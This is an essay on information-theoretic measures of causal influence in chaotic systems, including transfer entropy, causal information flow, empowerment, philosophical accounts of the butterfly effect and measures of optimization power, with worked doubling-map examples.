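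Each number scores 1 bit when we know the other 999, because it then determines the answer, and zero when we know none of them. Even 999 of the numbers together give no information about the answer, because the last one can still make the total odd or even. The thousand conditional scores add up to 1,000 bits, although the answer has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the scores are not shares of the outcome. When one number has a high conditional score, all the others can have equally high scores.

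Partial knowledge of the hidden numbers helps surprisingly little. Let the agent choose one number, and let each of m hidden numbers be even with a probability of 90 percent. The hidden numbers then have an odd total with probability

q = ½(1 − 0.8ᵐ)

and the capacity from the agent's number to the answer is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q. This is 0.53 bits for one hidden number, 0.20 for three, 0.008 for ten and 0.0001 for twenty. An observer could guess every one of the twenty numbers with 90 percent accuracy and still have almost no idea how the agent's choice affects the answer. Given the exact hidden numbers, the capacity is 1 bit in all four cases.

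### Who gets the credit for a shared bit

Transfer entropy automatically conditions on one thing, the target's own recorded past. Whether it detects an XOR therefore depends on where the second bit is stored. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, compare two systems to show this. In the first, X is a fresh fair bit at every step, and Y follows the rule

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁

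The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. In the second system, X and Y are independent fair bits drawn anew at each step, and a third series follows the rule Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both zero, although X and Y together determine Z completely.

James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy can overestimate information flow, as in the first system, and underestimate influence, as in the second. They define information flow from X to Y as information in Y whose cause lies solely in X's past. The first system has no such information. Neither X's past nor Y's past alone helps to predict Y, but together they predict it perfectly. An analyst who accounts for one variable's past first will therefore attribute the bit to the other variable.

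The information that two inputs provide about an output has four parts: the redundant part, which both provide, a unique part from each, and the synergy, which only the combination provides. The critique rests on the fact that conditioning on the second input removes the redundant part from the first input's score but adds the synergy. In an XOR of fair bits, all the information is synergy. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the past of a third series, detects the influences in the second system. But it gives 1 bit for X and 1 bit for Y, a total of 2 bits for a one-bit outcome, which is the parity problem on a small scale. James and colleagues conjecture that directed information and Ay and Polani's measure have the same flaw.

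Two of the three critics later helped to develop intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) computes it alongside ordinary transfer entropy in a study of spiral waves and treats any difference between them as a sign of synergy. This correction removes too much for chaotic amplifiers. In the first system, an agent that knows the present Y can choose X to make the next Y whatever it wants, yet the intrinsic transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. The critique is persuasive about where information comes from, but it doesn't show that 1 bit is the wrong value for how much X can change Y. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

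### Seeing a variable and setting it

In the XOR amplifier, observing N and setting it give the same result because nothing else in the model influences N. In larger systems, observing a variable and setting it can give different results, and Ay and Polani provide a calculus for distinguishing them. They describe a system as a network of mechanisms, each of which gives the probabilities of one variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. The product of all the mechanisms is the probability of observing a particular combination of values. To calculate the effect of setting a variable, they remove its mechanism from the product and use the chosen value wherever the variable appears as a cause.

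The causal information flow from A to B can also be calculated with other variables S held fixed by intervention. For each value s, the formula stays the same, but every probability in it, including the weights on the values of A, is the probability after an intervention sets S to s. The flow is the average of the results over all values s, weighted by their probabilities in the undisturbed system.

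In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two variables, X and Y, both copy a fair coin W. A fourth variable, Z = X XOR Y, is always 0 because X and Y are always equal. The flow from W to Z is therefore zero, as is the mutual information between W and Z given Y. But if an experimenter sets Y, it no longer follows W, while X still does. Z then changes whenever W changes, and the flow is 1 bit. Closing off one of the two routes has increased the flow. Ay and Polani acknowledge that this limits their comparison with dye in a river. Amounts of information, unlike amounts of matter, do not add up, so an experimenter cannot simply inject some noise and read off the flow in the undisturbed system.

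*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a related objection to all measures that rely on intervention. Intervening perturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the unperturbed flow. The paper proposes a measure that avoids intervention. The objection is particularly serious for chaotic amplifiers, because the score of 1 bit, or of 8 bits in the doubling map, requires holding every hidden detail fixed while varying the action, and nobody could do that with the weather outside a simulation.

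### Actions that vary and actions that could vary

Even when computed with the same knowledge of the state, the measures differ in which actions they include. Transfer entropy and directed information use the actions the agent actually takes. If those actions never vary, they have no entropy, and both measures are zero.

Causal information flow needs a distribution of interventions, because its formula weights the effect of each possible value of A by a probability. The calculus gives these effects even for values that never occur. Ay and Polani's weights are the probabilities A would have after someone had set S, so an action that never varies scores zero. An experimenter can also choose the weights. Effective information, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses as its starting point, always spreads the interventions evenly over the possible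 values. It depends only on the mechanism, so a switch scores the same however often it is used.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on the agent's habits, but it is calculated with the best distribution of kicks instead of an even one. In the doubling map, this makes little difference once the kicks have had time to spread. For an agent that starts at 0.3 and draws its kicks evenly from the whole range, the information at step 12 is 0.72 bits, compared with an empowerment of 1 bit, because 80 percent of the kicks lead to the same cell. At step 13 the values are 1.49 and 1.58 bits, and at step 20 both are 8. The agent's habits make a larger difference. If it uses only the weakest 256th of its range of kicks, its actual kicks provide 0.72 bits at step 20, while its empowerment is still 8.

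### Tests on coupled chaotic maps

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on chaotic systems in the paper that introduced it. One test used a row of 100 tent maps. The tent map doubles x if x is below one half and otherwise returns 2 − 2x, so like the doubling map it has a Lyapunov exponent of one bit per step. Each map in the row took a fraction ε of its input from its left neighbour:

xₙ₊₁(m) = f(ε xₙ(m − 1) + (1 − ε) xₙ(m))

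Here m is the position in the row, n is the step and f is the tent map. Schreiber recorded only whether each x was in the lower or upper half of its range. Without coupling, the transfer entropy was zero, although every map was chaotic. With weak coupling, it was about 0.86ε² bits from left to right and zero from right to left. The mutual information between one map and its neighbour a step later was zero in both directions.

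The coupling in this test makes the half of the interval a map occupies next slightly more likely to be the XOR of its own present half and its neighbour's. The neighbour's half alone therefore gives no information about the map's next half, and transfer entropy detects the coupling only because the map's recorded past includes its own half. The score is still just 0.002 bits or so at ε = 0.05, because recording only the halves leaves out the finer digits, which act as further hidden bits. With exact positions the coupling would be deterministic, and Schreiber notes that transfer entropy then grows without limit as the record becomes finer.

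The second test used a different chaotic map, f(x) = 2 − x², at all coupling strengths. Mutual information was above zero in both directions over part of the range, but transfer entropy against the direction of coupling stayed consistent with zero throughout. Near ε = 0.82 the row stopped changing, and both measures were zero.

Strong coupling can make chaotic systems synchronize, so that they follow the same path. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) reports that the transfer entropy between two oscillators then falls to zero in both directions, because each one's past contains no information that the other's past lacks. Transfer entropy can therefore detect coupling only when the oscillators are not synchronized. *A Local Approach for Information Transfer* (2018) estimated information transfer between two chaotic tent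 maps and found a flat zone that coincides with the zone of synchronization.

One variable can still influence another when the transfer entropy between them is zero. In an example by Ay and Polani, two variables start with opposite values, 0 and 1, and swap them at every step, either because each copies the other or because each inverts itself. Both mechanisms produce the same recordings, with zero transfer entropy, but the causal information flow is 1 bit for copying and zero for inverting. For the same reason, a push on one of two synchronized systems may well move the other, even though the transfer entropy computed from their recordings is zero.

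More recent tests show that partial synchronization has a milder effect. *Causal Dynamic Resonance* (2025) applied several methods to two Rössler systems, which are chaotic systems in continuous time, with one driving the other. Transfer entropy still identified the right direction when the systems' rhythms were almost perfectly locked, but another method, CD-DDA, did not. Systems with locked rhythms can still differ in amplitude, so the driver's past may contain information that the follower's past lacks. *Entropic and algebraic transcript-based tools in time series analysis* (2026) tested symbolic transfer entropy, which uses the rank order of successive values, and one other indicator of direction on coupled Hénon maps, which are chaotic and have two variables. Both indicators peaked at a coupling of about 0.6, where synchronization was weak. Above about 0.9, where synchronization was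 strong, both indicators were no larger than at some small couplings. Low transfer entropy between chaotic systems can therefore result from either very weak or very strong coupling.

### Influence in cellular automata

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by the same rule. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They used rule 54, under which the row develops a regular background pattern and small disturbances called gliders travel across it.

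For influence one cell to the right, the average transfer entropy was 0.080 bits given the target cell's last 16 states, and 0.193 bits given the other neighbour's state as well. The causal information flow was 0.523 bits. Most of this difference came from the background, where each cell repeats a sequence of up to four states. A cell's past there predicts its next state almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is close to zero. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell, and causal information flow was as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy was high only in the gliders, because a cell's past does not predict their arrival.

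When Lizier and Prokopenko shortened the record from 16 past states to one, the transfer entropy given the other neighbour rose to 0.521 bits, nearly the same as the causal information flow. They recommend first identifying the causes, by intervention if possible, and only then using transfer entropy to study how a system processes information. Without that first step, transfer entropy can give false positives, as it did between cells two places apart, where it was above zero although influence travels only one cell per step. The causal information flow and the transfer entropy given the cells in between were both correctly zero.

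Their accounting also gives the right total for the XOR of two independent series. It treats the uncertainty about a cell's next state as the sum of the information its past provides, the information one neighbour adds, and the information the other neighbour adds given the first. For Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁ these terms are 0, 0 and 1 bit, though the bit is attributed to whichever of X and Y is taken second.

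LuValle and colleagues included rules more irregular than the fairly orderly Rule 54 in their tests on a ring of 210 cells. They flipped one cell and, over the next 32 steps, counted how many of the cells within its reach differed from a run without the flip. Their coupling score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how far flips spread into and out of a ten-cell region with how long they persist inside it. Rule 30, which produces irregular patterns, scored 0.28, about twelve times the mean of 2,000 random pairs of rules. Rule 90, which sets each cell to the XOR of its two neighbours, scored 0.12. Every later cell under Rule 90 is the parity of some of the starting cells, so the rule is a working model of the long sum. Neither rule has a task to perform. LuValle and colleagues also stress that a single flip carries at most 1 bit of information, however many cells it changes.

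### Exact states and finite grids

Many chaotic systems have continuous states, and for these transfer entropy has a more basic problem. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a variable V whose next value follows exactly from its own present value and that of another variable, U. They prove that the transfer entropy from U to V is infinite if V's present value leaves a continuous range of next values open. If V's present value determines its next value, the transfer entropy is zero. For example, it is infinite for both of these rules when U and V are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1:

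V′ = U + V mod 1

V′ = 100(U + V) mod 1

Someone who knows U and V to two decimal places can predict V′ quite well under the first rule but not at all under the second. In practice, analysts get finite values only because their data are limited.

Bian and Bollt propose to divide the range into equal cells and compare the results on the same grid. For the map x → dx mod 1 with evenly spread starting points, the information between the present cell and the next is

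I = log₂(number of cells) − log₂ d

The doubling map with 256 cells scores 8 − 1 = 7 bits after one step and loses another bit with each further step, as in the work of Metzler and colleagues. More chaos therefore lowers this score, but it raises the empowerment of an agent whose kicks are initially too small for the sensor to resolve.

The result also depends on how one makes the information finite. When Bian and Bollt add a small random error to the output instead of dividing the range into cells, the information depends only on the size of the error, not on d. They reject this method because it cannot distinguish a map that stretches strongly from one that stretches little.

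### Four cases

Smirnov derives transfer entropy, Ay and Polani's information flow and nine other measures from one scheme for Markov chains, which are systems whose next state depends only on the present one. For a chaotic amplifier, a measure's score depends most on whether its formula includes the hidden state and which actions it counts.

The table applies these choices to the 256-cell sensor, which the agent reads once. The dial has 256 positions, one for each cell, and the amplifier is the doubling map at step 20. In the first three cases, the agent uses all its positions or kicks equally often. In the last case, the agent has the same dial but never moves it.

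If the start is unknown, every point between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A kick doesn't change this even spread, so the reading contains no information about the kick. Empowerment calculated from the exact state is still 8 bits. Transfer entropy and causal information flow would also be 8 bits if an analyst conditioned on the true start or held it fixed. Recordings of a real chaotic system rarely capture the start in enough detail, so transfer entropy calculated from them will usually be close to zero, while empowerment in a simulation of the same system can be high.

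| Measure, in bits | Direct dial | Amplifier, known start | Amplifier, unknown start | Action that never varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy and directed information | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, with the agent's own action probabilities | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, with evenly spread interventions | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Empowerment, using only what the agent knows | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
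| Empowerment, using the exact state | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

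## How can a storm depend on a butterfly that does not change its probability?

An agent that knows the doubling map's starting point has 8 bits of influence only if it can also choose its kick in fine detail. People usually describe a butterfly's action much more roughly, as flapping or not flapping. Park (2025), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that two seemingly conflicting claims are both true because of this roughness. Whether the butterfly flaps does not change the probability of a tornado long afterwards, but if it flapped and a tornado followed, that tornado very probably would not have occurred without the flap.

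In philosophers' terms, the tornado is probabilistically independent of the flap but counterfactually dependent on it. The opposite combination is more familiar. A rooster's crow is a good sign that sunrise is near, but the sun would rise without it.

### Park's argument

Park splits the state of the weather into the butterfly and everything else, and holds everything else at its exact actual state, k. Flapping covers a range of exact movements, since wings can beat in countless slightly different ways, and not flapping covers another. Because the rules are deterministic, each exact movement, together with k, determines whether there is a tornado in Texas at the later time.

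The movements that lead to a tornado do not form one block within either range. They lie in countless tiny patches, which Park compares to sprinkles in two cookies, one for flapping and one for not flapping. After enough time, mixing ensures that the sprinkles take up nearly the same share of both cookies:

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

The probabilities are equal because "flap" and "no flap" are rough descriptions. Ignorance about the rest of the atmosphere does not contribute, because k is exact.

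In an earlier version of the paper, Park (2023) illustrated this with the baker's map, asking which starting points end up in the top half of the square. These points form vertical stripes. After two steps there are two stripes, each a quarter of the square wide, so even a rough choice of starting point can guarantee ending up in the top half. After eleven steps there are 1,024 stripes, each 1/2,048 of the square wide. Any region of ordinary size then contains about as many points that end up in the top half as points that don't.

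The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the probabilities of the exact movements vary smoothly within each range. They can be unequal, but they must not follow the pattern of the sprinkles. The second is that mixing, which applies to regions with some volume, also spreads out the slice with no volume that is left when the background is fixed exactly. This could fail if the slice lay in a direction in which differences shrink, like that of the vertical pushes in the baker's map. Park replies that a flap that can change the tornado at all cannot lie wholly in such a direction. Park also simulated Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model of convection and found that a line of starting points spread over the whole region where the system settles. This makes the second assumption plausible for the atmosphere but doesn't prove it.

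The tornado depends on exactly how the butterfly flaps, because many small alterations to the flap would have led to no tornado. Likely events depend on the flap in the same way. For example, a few of the possible flaps would lead to no sunshine in the Mojave Desert.

Whether the butterfly flapped at all also matters. Suppose it did, and the tornado occurred. Without the flap, the later weather would have been different, like a new roll of the dice. A tornado at a particular place and time is very unlikely on any roll, so this one very probably would not have happened. Park points out that people accept everyday counterfactuals on the same basis, such as that an ice cube left on a counter would melt, even though a tiny share of the possible molecular arrangements would make it colder.

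This second kind of dependence relies on tornadoes being rare. Sunshine in the Mojave would very probably have occurred with or without the flap.

### A sneeze just before the storm

Suppose John sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but that is because it comes too late to matter. The tornado happens whether or not John sneezes, and however he does it, so its probability is 1 in both cases. In the butterfly's case, the tornado's probability is close to zero whether or not the butterfly flaps, but exactly how it flaps decides whether the tornado happens.

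Park concludes that an outcome can be probabilistically independent of an event for two opposite reasons. The outcome may be insensitive to the event, or so sensitive to it that the effects of roughly specified changes average out. In either case, we would find no correlation in records of flaps, sneezes and tornadoes.

Some meteorologists put the butterfly in the same class as the sneeze. In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. Park's argument assumes that the disturbance survives. If it dies out before it can grow, exactly how the butterfly flaps makes no difference. Counting tornadoes could not settle this disagreement, since both sides expect the same frequency with and without the flap.

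### Is the flap a cause?

The philosopher Barry Loewer takes the butterfly effect to mean that a flap can change the probability of a storm. Park thinks this is wrong over long times. Loewer has also suggested that we should hold only a rough description of the background fixed when judging what would have happened without the flap. Park objects that this creates dependence where there can be no influence. Suppose a storm occurs on a planet too far away for any signal from the butterfly to have reached it. Given only a rough description of that planet's earlier weather, the storm was unlikely. Loewer's method would therefore imply that without the flap on Earth, the storm probably would not have occurred.

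Many theories define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, given the background. On these theories the flap does not cause the tornado. It would count as a cause if we compared the exact flap, which made the tornado certain, with the loosely specified alternative of not flapping, which made it very unlikely. But the same kind of comparison would wrongly imply that choosing a penny over a nickel can raise the probability of heads. If someone tosses the penny and gets heads, the exact toss made heads certain, while a nickel would have given heads half the time.

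The flap has a better chance of counting as a cause under counterfactual theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur if C did, and would not occur if C didn't. The tornado strictly fails this test, because a few ways of not flapping also lead to a tornado. But almost nothing passes such a strict test, and even the melting ice cube fails it. Park considers two ways to relax it. The first accepts a very high probability in place of certainty, so the flap counts as a cause. The second, based on the work of Robert Stalnaker, assumes that there is a single closest alternative world without the flap. That world very probably has no tornado, so the flap very probably counts as a cause.

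Park concludes that there is no correct answer. Some people use "cause" for counterfactual dependence alone, and others for dependence that is also predictable. In daily life the two meanings nearly always agree, because people discover causes by noticing correlations and then testing whether changing one thing reliably changes another. In a chaotic system, one event can depend on another without the dependence being predictable, and ordinary usage doesn't determine whether that counts as causation. Lorenz said in 2008, the last year of his life, that he was still unsure whether a butterfly can cause a tornado.

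Park's verdict is convincing as an account of the word, and it explains why competent philosophers disagree about the case even though they all accept the mathematics. It matters less for measurement than for language, because researchers can calculate both kinds of dependence and report them separately.

### A wingbeat against background noise

*Does butterfly affect?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different route. Because small random disturbances constantly affect the real atmosphere, the post proposes comparing the whole range of possible futures with and without the wingbeat. It predicts that the wingbeat's effect will typically not exceed the background noise. It compares the butterfly to a speck of dust that makes supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point, start to freeze. Without that speck, another would soon have had the same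 effect.

In the comments, John Wentworth objected that supercooled water is not chaotic. Many different disturbances push it towards the same frozen state, while in a chaotic system each disturbance can change the outcome, like each number in the odd-or-even sum. The wingbeat therefore passes the counterfactual test of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. That test holds everything else fixed, including the noise. The post's author replied that Pearl's method averages over the other things that could have happened. Wentworth answered that this would be an interventional analysis, not a counterfactual one.

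An interventional analysis predicts what would happen if someone set a variable, averaging over everything unknown. A counterfactual analysis infers the unknown background from what actually happened, then changes one thing while keeping that background fixed. In the model Y = A XOR N, setting A to either value leaves the probability of Y = 1 at one half. But if A and Y were both 1, then N must have been 0, and changing A to 0 would certainly have changed Y to 0.

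Wentworth is right about Pearl's definitions, and the post is right that an average over the noise would show almost no effect. Another commenter added that noise is only what a forecaster has failed to track. A forecaster who tracked every other wingbeat on Earth could find that this one changes the chance of a tornado, but Park's argument shows that the forecaster would also have to know exactly how this butterfly flapped.

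The post's author wrote in the comments that Pearl's framework can measure, in bits, how much the butterfly caused the tornado. The number depends both on how much of the background we hold fixed and on how finely we describe the flap.

### Rough and exact kicks in bits

The doubling map can show the effect of describing the action more roughly. Suppose the agent starts at exactly 0.3 and its kicks range from 0 to 2⁻²⁰. A weak kick, from the lower half of that range, stands for not flapping, and a strong kick, from the upper half, stands for flapping. The agent uses both equally often, and within each half all kicks are equally likely.

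At step 20, the weak kicks lead to one half of the map's range and the strong kicks to the other. Knowing whether the kick was weak or strong gives 0.99 bits about the sensor reading, slightly less than 1 because two cells overlap both halves. One step later, the weak and strong kicks each cover the whole range exactly once. From then on, all 256 cells are equally likely after either kind of kick, so the information is exactly zero.

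A finer description of the kick stays informative about the sensor reading for longer. The table shows how many bits the reading shares with the kick when we divide the range of kicks into equal classes and know only which class the kick falls in.

| Description of the kick | Step 20 | Step 24 | Step 30 | Step 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 classes | 7.28 | 3.95 | 0 | 0 |
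| 65,536 classes | 8.00 | 7.95 | 5.82 | 0 |
| Exact kick | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Doubling the number of classes makes the information disappear one step later. The starting point is exact in every row, so the loss comes entirely from how the kick is described.

Park's two claims both hold if a "storm" means that the state is in one particular cell at step 30. The probability of a storm is 1/256 after either a weak or a strong kick. Yet if the agent kicked strongly and a storm followed, there is a 99.6 percent probability that a storm would not have followed a weak kick. At step 20, Loewer's reading would have been correct, because for nearly every cell one kind of kick doubles the probability to 1/128 and the other reduces it to zero.

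The sneeze corresponds to a kick only five steps before the reading. In that time, the effects of the possible kicks spread over less than a hundredth of a cell, so even an exact choice of kick carries no information unless a cell boundary is within reach. The score for exact kicks therefore distinguishes the flap from the sneeze, unlike the score for rough kicks.

Park accepts that each event in a chain from the flap to the tornado can raise the probability of the next, but only if the descriptions become finer the further back one goes. A tornado follows from a large temperature difference, which follows from cloud cover and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico, but earlier events need descriptions so fine that they no longer describe weather in any ordinary sense. In the doubling map, predicting the cell at step 20 takes nine binary digits of the state at step 19 and 28 digits of the starting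 point. If one records only the cells, each reading shares 7 bits with the next but none with the reading eight steps later. So even when each event in a chain strongly predicts the next, the first may carry no information about the last.

### Influence and causal specificity

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) replaced his 1973 definition with one that resembles the exact-kick score. Under the new definition, an event C influences an event E if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. In one of his examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the higher rank. The major's order is the cause of their advance, because the soldiers would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!", while changing the sergeant's order would have changed almost nothing.

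The butterfly influences the tornado in this sense, and so does almost everything else that happened in the atmosphere long before. Lewis knew that his definition admitted many spurious causes. For example, a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of a thrown rock, and so the way a bottle shatters when the rock hits it. He replied that such differences are small enough to ignore. That is true of the bottle but not of a chaotic system, where the same tiny pull can later make as much difference as any other cause.

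Lewis allowed that influence comes in degrees, though only roughly and along several dimensions. The philosopher James Woodward developed a related idea, causal specificity, which distinguishes a cause that works like a radio's tuning dial from one that works like its on-off switch. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) quantifies this idea with essentially the same formula as Ay and Polani's causal information flow. The paper applies the measure to a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, comparing the coding DNA with other factors.

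They also showed that specificity, like causal information flow, needs a probability distribution over the states of the cause. In the doubling map, for example, if all exact kicks are equally likely, knowing the kick gives only 0.037 bits of information about whether a storm occurs, because storms are so rare that there is little uncertainty to remove. An agent that chose a storm-producing kick half the time would raise this to 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment over the storm.

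We can also use information measures to find the level of detail at which a cause matters. Philosophers call a cause proportional if its description contains what is relevant to the effect and nothing more. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, for example, "red" is a better description of the cause than "scarlet". *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) builds on information measures to make this idea precise. Once we know that the colour is red, the exact shade adds no information about whether the pigeon will peck. In the doubling map at step 30, all 8 bits of information lie in details that the description "weak or strong" leaves out.

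But mutual information does not depend on whether similar causes have similar effects. Neither does a stricter measure of one-to-one specificity, which adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. On this measure, a dial with 256 positions, one for each cell, has the ideal score of zero. For an agent that starts at 0 and divides its kicks into 262,144 classes, the doubling map at step 30 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 classes lead to each cell. The score would be the same if the 1,024 classes for each cell were neighbours, as on an ordinary dial, instead of being scattered over the whole range of kicks.

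## Why is a large effect not yet steering?

At step 20 of the doubling map, an agent's kick determines which of the 256 cells its sensor reports. The agent can steer to a cell of its choice only if it can work out which kick leads there, and that depends on how precisely it knows its starting point.

### Steering with partial knowledge

Suppose the agent knows only that x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere in a particular interval of width 2^(−q). Twenty steps stretch this interval to a width of 2^(28−q) cells. The agent's kick determines where the stretched interval lies, but the agent cannot tell where in the interval the state will be.

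If q is 28, the interval is exactly one cell wide at step 20, and the agent can place it over any of the 256 cells. A random kick would reach a chosen cell with a probability of 1/256. The agent can make it certain, so it multiplies the probability by 256, which is 8 bits of steering. If q is 24, the interval covers 16 cells, and the agent can give a chosen cell a probability of at most 1/16, which is 4 bits. If q is 20, the interval covers the whole range, and each cell has a probability of 1/256 whatever the agent does. In general, the agent can steer by

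min(8, q − 20) bits, but never less than zero.

Empowerment computed from the exact state is 8 bits in all three cases, because the formula uses x₀ whether or not the agent knows it. If we compute empowerment from what the agent knows, it is 8, 4 and 0 bits, the same as the steering.

Once the interval is wider than a cell, each further step doubles the interval's width and reduces the agent's steering by one bit.

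| Start known to within | Steering at step 20, in bits | Steering at step 24 | Steering at step 28 | Empowerment from the exact state, at all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2⁻²⁸ | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2⁻³² | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely lets the agent steer only ten steps further ahead. An imprecise kick limits steering as much as imprecise knowledge of the starting state does, because later states depend only on the sum of the starting state and the kick, x₀ + a. If the agent knows x₀ to within 2⁻²⁸ and its kick varies at random over a range of the same width, its best chance of hitting a chosen cell at step 20 falls from 100 to 75 percent.

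### Reading the action off the outcome

The 8 bits of empowerment at q = 20 are real, but they are useful to someone other than the agent. At step 20 the sensor reads digits 21 to 28 of x₀ + a. Anyone who later learns x₀ exactly can subtract it and recover those digits of the kick. The outcome therefore records the agent's action, even though the agent could not have chosen that outcome.

The one-time pad, a method of encryption, works the same way. It adds a secret random key to a message. A recipient who has the key can subtract it and read the message, but a sender who has never seen the key cannot choose the encrypted text. In the doubling map, the later digits of the starting point play the role of the key.

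Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, distinguish controllability from observability; steering requires both. They call a system perfectly controllable at a state x if, for every final state, some action leads there from x with certainty. It is perfectly observable if the controller's measurement leaves no doubt about the initial state. A controller with both can bring the system to any chosen state. The doubling map at step 20 is perfectly controllable from every starting point, to the accuracy of one sensor cell. But an agent that knows only 20 digits of its starting point lacks perfect observability, which is assumed when empowerment is computed from the exact state.

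### Measures of optimization

Several writers have tried to measure steering directly, usually under the name of optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to rank all possible outcomes by preference and to ask how small a target the agent hit:

bits of optimization = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that wants one particular cell of the 256 and gets it scores 8 bits. If 15 other cells would have been just as good, it scores 4 bits.

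One of Yudkowsky's examples is a switch that will either save or destroy the world. Nobody knows its position, but someone can force it into the position that saves the world, which takes 1 bit of optimization. Merely flipping it would not help, as with the lamp in the dark corridor.

The score depends only on the outcome, so a high score can come from luck. An agent that ranks all 256 cells and then kicks blindly averages 1.4 bits, and once in 256 tries it gets the full 8. Anyone who picks the preference after the event can give any outcome the top score. Yudkowsky raises this problem with a coin tossed 30 times, asking how we know that no mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. He answers that assuming a mind is justified only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Naming one preferred cell out of 256 takes 8 bits, as many as describing the single outcome it would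 explain. The assumption shortens the description only when the same preference predicts further outcomes, which never happens with a chaotic amplifier that nobody directs.

Commenters on the post found other gaps. One noted that a moderately high score can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits suggests that there is none. Another pointed out that intelligence can influence some domains more than others. It is useless in fair roulette, more useful in blackjack and more useful still in chess. Roulette is close to a chaotic amplifier, because the croupier's throw determines the winning number but the croupier cannot pick it.

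*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior over time instead of by a single result. In such a system, part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a broad range, called the basin, despite disturbances along the way. A marble in a bowl fits this description. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, even if it is pushed at the beginning, so an agent with one early push has no empowerment over the marble's final position. The doubling map does the opposite, since it spreads a tiny interval of starting points over the whole range and magnifies every disturbance.

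An agent that knows 28 digits of the starting state can bring the doubling map to a chosen cell from anywhere, which satisfies part of Flint's definition. But it kicks only once, so it could not correct for a later jolt. A jolt of 2⁻²⁰, as large as the agent's strongest kick, could move the state at step 20 by up to half the range. If no jolt comes, the agent scores 8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. It does not yet form an optimizing system with the map under Flint's definition, because a disturbance can make it miss the chosen cell.

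John Wentworth, who defended the butterfly's causal role in the forum discussion, measures optimization by comparing two probability distributions. One, P, describes what happens with the optimizer at work, and the other, R, is a reference, such as what would happen if its actions were random. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D(P ‖ R) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / r(y)]

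In Wentworth's example, a marble may lie in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the 4 lower slots. Each of those slots is now four times as likely as before, so the divergence is 2 bits. The measure requires a reference distribution but no preference ordering.

### Why bits of optimization cannot grow with distance

Wentworth proved that an agent never has more bits of optimization over distant parts of the world than over its own actions. Suppose the action affects a first layer of the world, which affects a second, and so on, as with the states of a system at successive steps. Each later layer depends on the action only through the layer before it. The optimizing agent and the reference agent act differently, but each layer affects the next in the same way in both cases.

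Take any layer M and the next one, M′, and write D(M) for the divergence between the actual and the reference distribution of M. The divergence for both layers together splits up in two ways:

D(M, M′) = D(M) + D(M′ | M)

D(M, M′) = D(M′) + D(M | M′)

The term D(M′ | M) is the average divergence that remains in M′ once we know M. It is zero, because the world responds to M in the same way in both cases. The corresponding term D(M | M′) cannot be negative, since no divergence can. Therefore

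D(M′) ≤ D(M)

and the same step applies to every later layer.

A commenter on the proof illustrated it with a video game that accepts about 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player makes 36 million binary choices in an hour, so compared with random key presses, they can apply at most 36 million bits of optimization to anything in the game, however far it is from the keyboard. Information theorists know the theorem as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution stays uniform at every step, a falling divergence is the same as a rising entropy, so the order that an optimizer creates tends to fade.

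The theorem seems to fail for an agent that responds to what it observes. If the agent that knows 28 digits of its start always aims for the same cell, its kicks over many different starts are spread evenly over 256 strengths, exactly like those of an agent that picks at random. The divergence between the two agents is zero for the kicks but 8 bits for the sensor reading.

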